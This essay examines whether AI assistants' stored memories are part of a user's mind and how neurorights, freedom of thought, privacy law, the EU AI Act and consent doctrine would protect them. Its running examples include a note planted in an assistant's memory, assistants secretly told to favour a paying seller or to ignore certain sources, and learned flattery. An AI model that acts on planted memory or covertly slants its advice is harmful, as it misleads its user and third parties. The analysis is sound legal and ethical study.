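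White and Skorburg (2023), in *Why Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act Needs "Mental Data"*, support Palermos. The Act, a bill that never became law, would have regulated AI systems according to the harm they might cause. Their example is a dieting app that records when and where a user eats, who is with her and whether she has just exercised. Researchers have used such details, which look harmless individually, to distinguish meals from snacks and to detect bingeing or fasting. If the app's advice also becomes part of how she controls her eating, White and Skorburg want the law to treat the details as mental data and the app as high-risk.

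One reply to the complaint that the extended mind is too contested for lawmakers is to compare it with sentience, the capacity to have feelings. Philosophers disagree about sentience too, yet Britain extended its animal welfare law to octopuses and crabs after a scientific review judged them likely to be sentient. The comparison shows that a law can use a disputed concept. But lawmakers could decide about crabs as a group, whereas the same app may be part of one user's thinking and a toy to another, so someone would have to find out which it was for each user.

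### Shared records, surveillance and bug fixes

Under what Clowes and colleagues call the "For My Eyes Only" principle, only the person whose mind a resource extends should have access to that resource. They raise two difficulties for this principle and a third for any general ban on manipulation.

People share some of the resources they think with. Clowes and colleagues describe an app that tells its users about works of art from DBpedia, a version of Wikipedia that software can read. If DBpedia is part of several users' minds, giving each of them a private copy would achieve nothing, because anyone could still read the public version. It would also do harm, because public scrutiny gets errors corrected. The consultant also shares her assistant's underlying model with millions of people, but she doesn't share her diary with them. A defender of the principle could therefore apply it only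 to information that is already private. That answers the objection but concedes that being part of someone's mind is not enough to make a thing private.

The second difficulty is that a provider can't tell which records are part of a user's mind without studying how she uses them, including how often she consults her diary and whether she believes what she finds there. Studying this would itself invade the mental privacy the provider is trying to respect. This counts heavily against any rule that protects only true extensions of the mind. Encrypting every user's records by default avoids the problem, because nobody has to decide whose diary qualifies.

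The third concerns corrections. Suppose someone relies on an app for facts about women's basketball, and its maker fixes a bug that has been giving her a wrong answer. If the app is part of her mind, the maker has replaced one of her beliefs without asking. A blanket ban on manipulation would forbid this, although she would probably be annoyed if the maker left the bug. Asking her first might not help much, since the maker would need to know who she was. This leaves the question of whether she could consent to such changes in advance.

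The fix could be called harmless because it gives the consultant the accurate information she wanted from the app, whereas the planted note does the opposite. But this means judging an alteration by whether it serves the user's purposes, so the fact that someone altered part of her mind no longer shows that she has been wronged. This test also won't settle every case, because a provider that corrected the consultant's political opinions could say that it was giving her accurate information too.

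### Are written records like thoughts?

Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights*, thinks Palermos has confused two different kinds of thing. Capriati starts from the intuition that copying the files on a phone is less serious than reading a mind. He suggests that people value their thoughts partly because thoughts never fit perfectly into language, whereas a diary is already in words, so it can be copied from one device to another. Usefulness can't explain the difference, because a walker on a dark mountain might well prefer losing her hazy memory of the path to losing the phone that recorded it. Capriati also doubts that people would accept the same penalties for altering someone's files as for manipulating her mind through torture.

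Comparing a planted note with torture is unfair, because torture also involves pain and terror. A better comparison is a painless procedure that puts one false memory in someone's brain. It is less obvious that this would be much worse than planting the same claim in records she trusts completely.

Capriati's point about language is better, but it does little to ease worries about privacy. He describes a 2023 experiment that used brain scans and AI to decode people's thoughts with impressive accuracy, though not word for word. The procedure was long and needed their consent. Anyone with the consultant's password could read her exact words in her diary, so it would be far more useful to a rival supplier than a scan. Even if a diary differs in kind from a thought, losing it could do her more harm.

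His remark that "we are not what we write" also fits the way people use assistants. The consultant tries out arguments that she later rejects, and a stranger who read them as her beliefs would misunderstand her. This is a reason to doubt that everything in her account is part of her mind, and also a reason to keep strangers out of the account.

Gertler accepts that the notebook has as good a claim to be part of Otto's mind as his standing beliefs, the ones he holds without currently thinking about them. But she concludes that standing beliefs matter less than philosophers suppose, and that only what is going on in his mind now is mental in the full sense. On her view, Inga's stored memory of the address counts as mental only because it can affect what she goes on to think, so equating the notebook with that memory does little to raise the notebook's status. Her view fits the case of the planted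 note, which has no effect on the consultant until she thinks about the bids.

### If the assistant is part of her, so are its mistakes

The extended view might also make the consultant responsible for the assistant's errors. Clowes and colleagues imagine a recruiter, Janet, who relies on an AI system to assess candidates. The system turns out to discriminate by sex or ethnicity. If it is a tool, much of the blame seems to belong to its developer, because Janet couldn't see how the software worked. If it is part of her mind, the biased decisions came from her own thinking, and people are usually responsible for what their own thinking produces.

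The same reasoning applies to credit. An architect who designs a building with drawing software deserves the praise for it, and nobody thinks the software's maker designed the building. It would be awkward for the consultant to claim her assistant's good ideas as her own while blaming the provider for the bad ones.

Providers could benefit from the theory that an assistant is part of its user's mind. If the consultant recommends the wrong supplier because her assistant slanted its comparison, the provider could argue that the mistake was a lapse in her own thinking. Treating an attack on the assistant as an attack on her would protect her, but it would also make her responsible for the assistant's ordinary failures.

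People are not fully responsible for everything that happens in their own brains. If someone secretly drugged the consultant and she gave bad advice as a result, most of the blame would go to whoever drugged her. A defender of the extended view can treat the planted note the same way. On the embedded view, she may still be partly to blame, since a professional who passes on a tool's answer without checking it may be negligent. On both views, it makes more sense to ask who could have foreseen the error, who could have prevented it and who profited. Janet could have compared the system's choices with her own judgment of a few candidates, but only the developer could have examined how the system was built.

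### Protection that rests on dependence and harm

The consultant relies on her assistant whether or not it is part of her mind. Stealing a wheelchair does more harm than stealing a garden chair of the same price because its user depends on it, whether or not it counts as part of her body. Legal protection for assistants could likewise depend on how much a person relies on one, how easily she could replace it or notice tampering, and what happens to her if it fails.

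English courts have protected people from mental harm inflicted at a distance without treating their devices as part of their minds. The Independent reported the case of a man named Ireland, who harassed three women over three months with repeated phone calls, mostly at night, in which he said nothing or breathed heavily. The women suffered psychiatric illness, and the courts accepted that this could be bodily harm even though he never touched them. The ruling would help the consultant only if tampering with her assistant made her ill, but lawmakers could recognize other harms, such as losing the ability to work.

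Protection of this kind covers more of what an assistant does. A new recommendation or a slanted summary is unlikely to count as part of the user's mind, but either can mislead her badly. This protection also avoids an odd result of the trust-and-glue conditions, which give a careless user who believes everything a better claim to protection than a careful one. And it gives the most protection to the people Carter and Palermos were most concerned about. They mention Thomas Dixon, whose memory of events was severely damaged in a car accident and who uses Twitter as a substitute. Losing those records would be a disaster for him, whether or not they are part of his mind.

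If the mind is only in the brain, though, a person whose device is taken away has more to prove. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, known as Patient R, whose brain implant warned her of epileptic seizures. She came to feel that it had given her new abilities, which she couldn't separate from the device. After several years its manufacturer ran short of money and forced her to have it taken out, and her distress lasted for years. If her mind is only in her brain, the removal violated her mental integrity because of what it did to her afterwards. If the implant was part of her mind, the removal was itself a violation, and she would have less need to prove any further effect.

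Users of AI assistants would have serious difficulty proving that interference harmed them. The consultant might never be able to show that a planted note changed her recommendation, since she could have chosen the more expensive supplier anyway. She would have even less evidence of harm if a stranger read her diary for a year and did nothing with it. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by forbidding the intrusion itself, as they do when they make it an offence to open someone else's mail. But the reason for forbidding it would then be her privacy, not any harm she suffered.

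Some people won't regret losing the extended view's stricter rule. Tesink and colleagues point out that under it, prison could violate a person's mental integrity just by separating him from his phone, even if he suffered no further effect. By the same logic, a teacher who confiscated a student's phone for the afternoon might violate the student's mental integrity too. A rule based on harm can treat these cases differently, according to how much harm each one causes.

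Harms are also easier to outweigh than rights. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company that tests a memory app on people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to rely on it. The company then wants to redesign the app for millions of others and can't afford to maintain the old version. The benefit to millions might justify the harm to the testers if only harm counts, but if the app is part of the testers' minds, the company would be taking something from them that it had no right to trade. Dependence alone can also create duties. A doctor, for example, may not drop a patient halfway through treatment just because someone else would benefit more. But such a duty might not last as long as the testers needed the app, or bind whoever bought the company.

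## Do neurorights and freedom of thought protect thinking done with an assistant?

Neurotechnology means devices that read or alter the activity of the nervous system, such as headbands that record the brain's electrical signals during meditation. Neurorights are proposed or enacted rights that protect the brain and mind against misuse of neurotechnology. They do little for the consultant, because most of them cover signals that a sensor picks up from her body, and she tells her assistant what she thinks in words. Freedom of thought is a much older right that isn't limited to such signals, but whether it covers a diary on a company's computers is unsettled. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI could cover a slanted assistant, but only if the slant does significant harm.

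### Two proposals from 2017

Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, proposed four rights:

- **Cognitive liberty**, in their version, is the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology.
- **Mental privacy** protects brain information that a device has recorded, including signals the person can't consciously control.
- **Mental integrity** protects people from harmful, unauthorized changes to their neural activity.
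- **Psychological continuity** protects a person's identity, including her habitual thoughts and preferences, from changes she did not agree to.

In the same year, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues published four ethical priorities for neurotechnology and AI. These later became the five rights that the NeuroRights Foundation promotes. *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* lists them as mental privacy, personal identity, free will, protection against bias, and fair access to technology that enhances the mind. Fair access is the only one about getting the technology rather than being safe from it.

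Ienca and Andorno's list depends closely on devices, as their test for mental integrity shows. An action threatens mental integrity only if it directly manipulates neural signaling, lacks the person's informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. The false note about the cheaper supplier clearly meets only the consent condition. It reached the consultant as ordinary text on a screen, and a mistaken recommendation is not a psychological injury. Even if her assistant is part of her mind, its memory has no neural signals to manipulate.

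The right to psychological continuity comes closer to protecting thinking done with an assistant, because a violation doesn't require harm. Ienca and Andorno apply it to advertisers who test images that last less than 30 milliseconds, too short for viewers to notice. A slanted summary also influences its reader without her noticing how. But they define a violation as a change to neural functioning, and every conversation changes that. To cover assistants, the right would need a test that separates abusive influence from ordinary persuasion.

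Other writers give cognitive liberty a wider meaning. An early definition, quoted in *On Neurorights* (2021), was the right to control one's "own consciousness and electrochemical thought process". The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz includes the freedom to choose the means of changing one's mind. An assistant is one such means, so Bublitz's version could protect someone who wants to think with one, or who refuses to when her employer insists. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, already use cognitive liberty to argue against assistants that discourage users from relating to them as humanlike.

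### Chile and the Emotiv headset

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity. It also requires lawmakers to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, brought the first major case. He had bought an Emotiv headset that recorded his brain's electrical activity and stored the recordings on the company's servers. He complained that he couldn't export the recordings without a paid license and that Emotiv kept them for research. Emotiv answered that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymized the research data. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. It held that research on his data required his specific consent, even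 if the data were anonymous, and ordered Emotiv to delete them.

*Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) calls the deletion a direct consequence of Chile's new legislation. But the court also relied on the older right to private life, so Girardi might have won without the amendment.

A Chilean who wanted a provider to delete her diary would have trouble using the clause on brain activity. If the clause covered her diary because the words came, in a loose sense, from her brain, it would cover everything anyone writes. The amendment's general requirement to respect mental integrity is more promising because it applies to all technology, but it doesn't specify what an assistant would have to do to violate it.

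A separate Chilean bill would treat neural data like organs. *Is Mental Privacy a Component of Personal Identity?* explains that under this approach a company would need explicit permission to collect the data and could not trade in them even with permission. A similar rule for chats would have prevented Character.AI from offering its users' conversations for sale.

The comparison between neural data and organs is weak, though. Wajnerman Paz (2022), in *Is Your Neural Data Part of Your Mind?*, objects that neural data contain no organic material. He suggests protecting them because they carry information uniquely tied to one person's brain. That reason applies poorly to a chat log, because the assistant wrote much of it.

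### How American states define neural data

Five American states have laws on neural data. Colorado and California passed theirs in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's legislature has also passed a bill, but the governor had not signed it when Pluribus News published *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026). Most of these laws add neural data to a list of "sensitive" data that companies must handle more carefully. Vermont's law requires consent, limits what companies can use the data for, and makes them assess the risks, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026).

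Suppose the consultant wears a headband that roughly estimates how focused she is. That evening she types in her diary that she is afraid of losing the hospital group and no longer trusts her own judgment about the bids. The diary entry reveals far more about her mind, but the state laws protect the headband's data.

*The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four state definitions of neural data. California's covers information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system", if it is "not inferred from nonneural information". The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. Connecticut's definition mentions only "an individual's central nervous system". Colorado's requires data that "can be processed by or with the assistance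 of a device". Montana's excludes "the downstream physical effects of neural activity", such as movement, which includes typing.

| | Data it covers | The headband's brain signal | The typed diary entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Measurements of either nervous system | Covered, with extra protection if a company uses it to infer something about her | Not covered |
| Connecticut | Measurements of the central nervous system | Covered | Not covered |
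| Colorado | Measurements of either nervous system that a device can process | Covered, unless the law requires use for identification | Not covered |
| Montana | Measurements of either nervous system and data from neurotechnology | Covered, but perhaps only if the company also handles genetic data | Not covered |

Colorado's law places neural data within "biological data", which it defines as data used to identify someone. Victory concludes that the law may cover very little, because companies rarely identify people by their brain signals, but Magee and colleagues read the identification requirement as applying only to other biological data, such as eye movements. The problem with Montana's law is which companies it covers. The legislature added its neural data rules to a genetic privacy law and may have kept that law's definition of a company by accident.

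A lawyer could argue that typing is neural data because the nerves carry signals from the brain to the fingers. Victory raises this possibility to show that a broad definition would be unworkable. Such a definition would also protect the wrong thing, because it would cover the consultant's finger movements regardless of what she typed, treating a confession the same as a recipe.

Ordinary privacy law still applies to her diary. An entry about her health, for instance, could count as sensitive in many states. California also treats the contents of email and text messages as sensitive, unless the company holding them is the intended recipient. A provider could argue that it is the intended recipient of everything she types to its assistant.

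State attorneys general would enforce most of the neural data bills introduced in 2026. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) reports that a few, including two in Illinois, would also let individuals sue. Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can still act against unfair or deceptive business practices involving neural data. That power isn't specific to brain signals, so the commission could also act against an assistant provider that lied about what it did with chats.

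### UNESCO's wider category

In November 2025 the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It covers neural data and "non-neural data that can be used to infer mental states", in the words of a brochure from three national commissions for UNESCO. Feinholz (2026) explains in *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* that the draft classed both kinds of data as sensitive personal data.

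Read literally, this second category includes the consultant's diary, because someone could infer from her entries that she is frightened. But the brochure's examples are eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance, which all come from sensors. The Recommendation is also about neurotechnology, so a provider could reasonably argue that it was never meant for typed conversations.

If it does apply to them, its rules on work would be useful. It asks governments to stop employers from using data that reveal mental states for purposes workers haven't agreed to, or sharing the data without workers' explicit approval. That would restrict what a hospital group could do with doubts that staff confided to a company assistant.

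Its rules on influence are narrower. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that they would ban the use of neural data in manipulative recommendation systems and restrict its use for "nudging" (gently steering people's choices). These rules would not cover an assistant that slants its summaries using only a user's written notes, because it uses no neural data.

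The Recommendation isn't legally binding, but according to Inside Privacy it could influence later laws, much as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU AI Act. Whether it helps users of assistants may depend on whether lawmakers copy the wide definition or only the list of sensors.

### Protecting inferences instead of signals

According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*, Marcello Ienca and Duke University ethicist Nita Farahany worry that neural data laws protect raw recordings but not the conclusions companies draw by combining them with other data. They fear companies could still sell inferences about someone's mental health or politics.

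With Patrick Magee, they propose a category called cognitive biometric data. It would include neural data and any other "biometric and biosensor data", such as heart rate and eye movements, from which someone could infer a mental state. They want this data to have at least informed consent, limits on collection and use, rights to see and correct it, and good security. Most privacy laws already have such rules for sensitive data. In a survey they cite of 23 jurisdictions, 17 required companies to explain themselves and get people's agreement first, and all 23 required security measures.

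Their proposal would remove much of the difference in how data from different sensors is protected, but it would still treat sensor data differently from words. It probably wouldn't cover the consultant's typed diary. If she dictated the entry, the recording might be covered because software can detect stress in her voice, but the transcript would not be. Magee and colleagues mention a broader definition that covers any data from which someone could infer a mental state, whatever its source. They prefer their own because a legal standard that names the source of the data is clearer and easier to apply.

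Similarly, the EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotions from biometric data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they apply to software that infers a person's mood from how she types, but not from what she writes.

Others want rules that apply whatever the source of the data. Pintarelli and Oxley (2025), in *Beyond neural data*, call for protection against inferences about people's mental states across technologies. Oxley runs Synchron, which makes brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in rules that don't single out his industry, but Solove (2026), a privacy scholar, reaches a similar view in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*. Solove calls neural data laws necessary but far from sufficient, because AI can learn so much about mental activity from other data. He wants lawmakers to rethink how they regulate personal data in general.

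A rule on inferences would suit an assistant's memory, since about half of the ChatGPT entries that Dash and colleagues studied contained psychological information. But it would be hard to apply, because an assistant must infer what its user wants in order to help her. If every such inference required explicit permission, the consultant would have to approve a stream of notes such as "prefers cautious suppliers". Browsing histories and shopping receipts also reveal what people think, so nearly all personal data might count as sensitive.

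Victory suggests that lawmakers decide which uses and outcomes concern them. A law could let the assistant infer that the consultant is anxious so that it can answer her more gently, but forbid the provider from selling that inference or using it to choose her ads. Such a law would protect her without anyone having to decide whether her diary resembles a brain scan.

### Freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may sometimes limit how people act on a religion or belief, but they may not limit thought itself, even in an emergency. Few other rights are absolute. The right to privacy in Article 17, for example, allows exceptions such as a lawful search.

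In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, the United Nations expert on freedom of religion or belief, suggested that freedom of thought might include the right not to reveal one's thoughts, not to be punished for them and not to have them impermissibly altered. He suggested it might also require states to provide conditions in which people can think freely.

Whether the protection against revealing thoughts covers the consultant's diary depends on what counts as thought. The psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones argued in 2019 that thought should include outward actions that are arguably part of thinking, such as writing a diary or searching the internet. His argument resembles the one about Otto's notebook. If the consultant works out what she believes by writing to her assistant, a government that reads the conversation is observing her thinking as it happens. *Mental privacy* (2025) goes further, arguing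 that if thought is inviolable, any data that can reveal it should be too.

Extending the absolute right to freedom of thought to written thinking would change criminal justice a great deal, because courts regularly infer what a defendant intended from letters, messages and diaries, and they could no longer use any of them. Judges would probably make exceptions, which might later extend to unspoken thoughts. It seems safer to keep the absolute right narrow and strongly protect written thinking under the right to privacy.

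Ienca and Andorno take a similar view even of brain scans. They think the right to mental privacy can have exceptions, and that a court might sometimes allow a scan without consent in a serious criminal case. They are less sure whether such a scan would force someone to testify against himself. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes a suspect's answers to questions, which depend on his will, from evidence that exists independently of it, such as documents that police obtain with a warrant. A diary already written would usually count as such a document.

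Freedom of thought may be more useful against attempts to steer people's thinking than against attempts to read it. Suppose a government ordered a provider to make its assistant favor the ruling party. The assistant's records would not need to count as thought, because the government would be trying to change the beliefs in users' heads. Shaheed's phrase "impermissibly altered" covers this case without requiring a theory of where the mind ends. It is harder to decide what is impermissible, since governments also try to change people's beliefs through speeches and health campaigns. Whether the influence is secret would be one sensible test, because people can reject an argument only if they know someone is making it.

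The treaty binds states, not companies or sales agents, so the consultant could not sue her provider under Article 18. She might argue, though, that her government had a duty to pass laws protecting her.

### Mental integrity in European law

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to "respect for his or her physical and mental integrity". It does not mention brain signals, so it could in principle cover harm that someone does through an assistant. But its specific requirements, such as informed consent and a ban on selling parts of the body, concern medicine and biology. Ienca and Andorno observe that European law has treated mental integrity mainly as a right to mental health. Such a right would probably not help the consultant, who is healthy but mistaken about a supplier.

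The Charter also mainly binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law, so in practice a European user would have to rely on more specific laws. The GDPR already covers her chats as personal data, whether or not they reveal anything about her brain. But Magee and colleagues point out that it gives information about a person's mind special protection only if that information falls into a listed category, such as health or political opinions. The consultant's doubts about a supplier don't fall into any of these categories, so they get no special protection.

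### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation, whatever data the system uses. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive".
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
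3. This causes someone to make a decision she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose a provider took money from the more expensive supplier and secretly instructed the consultant's assistant to favor it. If she then recommended that supplier's bid and the hospital group overpaid by millions, the ban would probably apply. The ban covers harm to people other than the user, and under the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm.

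Each condition excludes some cases, however. In the e-book experiment, assistants with hidden sales instructions changed what many people chose, but a slightly worse e-book is not significant harm. Other laws, such as those on undisclosed advertising, might apply instead. The people who wrote with a slanted assistant changed their opinions about the death penalty, but they made no decision that harmed anyone. The instruction that made Grok ignore sources critical of Elon Musk would be hard to punish for the same reason. The ban protects people's beliefs from manipulation only when those beliefs lead to a harmful decision.

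Unintended slants are also hard cases. A model might favor one supplier because of patterns in its training text, although nobody told it to. The second condition covers effects as well as aims, but the word "purposefully" in the first suggests that someone or something must be using the technique for a purpose. Flattery that a model has learned from users' approval raises the same question.

A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has a similar threshold for harm but doesn't require a subliminal or deceptive technique. A shopping assistant that used Otto's failing memory to sell him the same expensive insurance policy every month might violate this ban.

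Neither ban fits the planted note well. The sales agent doesn't sell or run the consultant's assistant, and the assistant's provider didn't deceive anyone.

The consultant would find the third condition as hard to prove as the effect of the planted note. She can complain to a regulator, which is better placed to prove it because it could examine the provider's instructions and compare the choices of many users.

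### Does anyone need new rights?

Some critics think neurorights duplicate rights people already have. *Neurorights* (2026), an article on legal reform in Brazil and elsewhere, notes that some scholars see them as updated versions of existing human rights. Ienca and Andorno partly agree. They describe psychological continuity as a special case of the right to identity, and they see no reason in principle why privacy law couldn't cover brain data.

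They reply that brain data still need their own rules, because people can't filter what their brains give off. Someone can decide not to publish her phone number, but she may not know what a headset has recorded. This is a good reason to treat a brain signal differently from a diary, in which the consultant chose every word. But some of what an assistant stores is also more like the headset's recording than the diary. She chose to tell the assistant about her meetings, but she did not choose to reveal that she avoids conflict, which the assistant might infer from a year of entries.

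A second complaint is that neurorights are vague. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025) observes that many discussions of neurorights never define "brain data" and that existing definitions vary in breadth, as the differences between the American states show. Defenders answer that the four rights of 2017 meet the legal scholar Philip Alston's criteria for new human rights. *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy* summarizes the criteria: the rights must be valuable to society, consistent with existing law, precise enough to create duties, and likely to win international agreement. UNESCO's vote is some evidence of agreement. But the rights are precise largely because they refer to devices and neural signals, and they would become less precise if lawmakers extended them to cover assistants.

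Critics also warn of rights inflation, in which each new right makes the others count for less. Ienca and Andorno answer that cognitive liberty can't cause inflation, since it underlies every other freedom and so can't be reduced to any of them. But cognitive liberty could be this important without needing to be a separate right. If people must be able to think freely in order to speak or worship freely, the older rights may already largely protect thinking.

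A more practical worry for users of assistants is that neural data laws will distract from better privacy laws. *Brain Data in Context* (2024) argues that stressing what is special about brain privacy could weaken efforts to pass stronger privacy laws generally. Victory adds that neural data laws encourage people to exaggerate what brain-reading devices can do. A legislature might protect the data collected by brain-reading headbands and believe it had dealt with mental privacy, even though far more people were confiding in chatbots.

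Lawmakers can do both at once, as Vermont did when it put its rules on neural data into a general privacy law. But extending the "sensitive" label to diaries like the consultant's would give her only limited protection, because in most of these laws the label mainly requires a company to ask before it uses the data. If she agreed without reading the request, the provider could still do much of what it could do before.

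## What would count as real consent?

Many data laws let a company use a person's data once that person agrees. In medicine and data protection, consent is usually valid only if the person has the relevant information, understands it, agrees freely to something specific and can withdraw later. The GDPR sets similar conditions and also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. The consultant clicked "I agree" when she opened her account and has not changed the memory settings since. By these standards, she has consented to little of what her provider now does with her diary.

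### How present practice measures up

The consultant lacks some of the information she would need to give real consent, since she may not be able to see everything her assistant stores about her. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, suggests that assistants show a short notice whenever they store something, explaining what kind of information it is, why they are storing it, how long they will keep it and what the risks are. Users also may not know who reads their chats. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI, alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

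Even a full explanation can leave someone with the wrong idea. Zaman and Hoque point out that OpenAI's guidance describes ChatGPT's memory mainly as a place for things the user wants kept. A user who had read that guidance would not expect ChatGPT to store a remark about her living conditions, or to save 96% of its memory entries without being asked, as Dash and colleagues found.

Research volunteers get better terms. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use their memories, participants gave informed consent before the researchers collected anything and could edit their memory profiles before submitting them. Their task took 30 minutes, while the consultant has kept her diary for years.

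She agrees to memory fairly freely, at least at first, because she can switch it off and still use the assistant. She has less choice about sending her provider readable text, since the largest models run only on its machines. An employee whose company chose the assistant has even less choice, and European regulators generally doubt that workers can freely consent to what their employers ask.

Current practice is worst at meeting the requirement that consent be for a specific purpose. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for assistants that accompany people through daily life, argues that consent should specify what an agent may sense, remember, infer, share, recommend and execute. The consultant might want her assistant to remember that the finance director dislikes long contracts, but not to email him a shorter one. Purposes can also change after she agrees. Holland & Knight (2026) describes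 a lawsuit, Khan v. Figma, which alleges that the design-software company changed its terms and then opted customers in to AI training on their content.

Users can withdraw consent, but they can't fully undo what they shared. They have to delete the same fact separately from the assistant's memory, chats and connected apps, and this doesn't remove copies that another company already has. It also doesn't remove a conversation's influence from a model already trained on it.

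European law doesn't require consent for every use of personal data. A provider can sometimes rely on another legal basis, such as needing the data to deliver the service its customer ordered, so memory that is on by default isn't automatically unlawful. But a provider that relies on another basis shouldn't claim that its users chose to be remembered.

### Clicking "I agree" in court

In May 2026 Amargo Couture, a Californian who had asked ChatGPT about her health and finances, sued OpenAI. PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims* reports that she alleges tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent Meta and Google the topics of users' conversations along with their email addresses. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in August to dismiss the case, arguing that Couture had consented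 to its terms of use and privacy policy, which tell users that information about them, "including their prompts, may be disclosed to third parties".

OpenAI's argument addresses whether Couture had the information, while her amended complaint is more about what a user would understand. The complaint quotes an OpenAI report that calls ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" consulted by 40 million people a day, and alleges that the company pushes people to tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise save for a doctor or close friend. OpenAI answers that its policy makes no exception for health or budgeting questions, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026). That may be a good reading of the contract, but a user who asks about a symptom because OpenAI's marketing encouraged it could easily expect more privacy than the policy offers.

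Judge Marilyn Huff tentatively set a hearing for November 2, but no ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

Other judges in California have reached different results on similar questions. In August, a federal judge refused to move a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas, even though xAI's terms required it. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that the judge found Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not make those terms conspicuous enough. In September, another judge dismissed a suit over voice data because the plaintiff had agreed, when he opened his account, to let Meta use his personal data, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. The Grok ruling concerned only where the case would be heard, but if a company hasn't shown a user its terms clearly enough to bind her to its choice of court,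 it is hard to see how she could have agreed to what they say about her data.

Couture also relies on California's wiretapping law. Batt (2026) explains in *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In* that the law requires affirmative, informed agreement, and that clicking "I agree" on a generic privacy policy might not be enough. Damages are $5,000 per violation, which could become a very large sum for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But Batt notes that companies could defeat most such claims by being open about what they share. A win for Couture might therefore make requests for permission clearer without reducing how much companies share.

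Poor information can also make it harder to sue. In July a judge dismissed a suit that accused Google of tracking people's emails, chats and video calls through Gemini, though the plaintiffs may try again. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the plaintiffs had not been specific enough about what data Google accessed or what harm they might suffer. The consultant would have the same difficulty, because her provider doesn't show her the details she would need for a complaint.

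### Inferences nobody could foresee

Suppose the consultant, fully informed, agrees to let her assistant store her diary for ten years. In the sixth year, a new model detects that her sentences have become simpler and that she repeats herself, and infers that she may be developing dementia. She agreed to have her words stored, but nobody could have told her at the start what software would eventually infer from them.

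Medical researchers have a similar problem with donated tissue, because they can't list every future experiment that might use it. One solution is broad consent, in which donors agree to a general kind of research and an ethics committee reviews each project. The consultant could likewise agree to any inference that helps with her work, but not to those that help an insurer. But she would have to trust her provider to apply that distinction, since no committee checks what it infers.

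*ComBodied Agents* recommends separating facts that users supply from the model's inferences. Users could then accept a long storage period for their own words and a short one for the inferences. Asking them about each inference would mean many requests, and it could also reveal things they don't want to know. Some people would rather not know their risk of dementia, for example, and a request to store that inference would reveal it.

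Software could instead predict what she would agree to. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a paper on training models with people's preferences about memory, warns that such a prediction is not consent to collect, keep or disclose anything. Preferences learned from many people may also differ from hers. Even if the prediction were perfect, she would not have made the decision herself, which matters for consent.

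### People who never agreed to anything

The finance director has never used the consultant's assistant, but it stores his opinion of long contracts. It may also store which of his colleagues the consultant finds difficult and what a friend told her about a divorce. Her consent can't cover these people, however well informed she is.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain what might be wrong here. It holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the norms of the setting where it was shared. Zaman and Hoque apply the theory to users' own health questions, but it applies at least as well to other people's secrets. The finance director expects a consultant to write down what he says in a meeting and use it in her advice. He probably doesn't expect a technology company to keep it, combine it with her other notes and perhaps train a model on it.

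Requiring consent from everyone a user describes to an assistant would be unworkable, and sometimes cruel. A woman asking an assistant how to leave a violent husband would need his permission to describe him. People have always talked about others with friends and doctors, and written about them in diaries, without asking permission, often for good reasons.

The GDPR gives the finance director some rights. Its exemption for purely private activities doesn't cover a consultant's notes about a client, because they are professional, and her provider also has duties towards him. But those rights are awkward to use. If he asked for everything the provider held about him, the provider would have to search strangers' private conversations for his name and show him parts of the consultant's diary.

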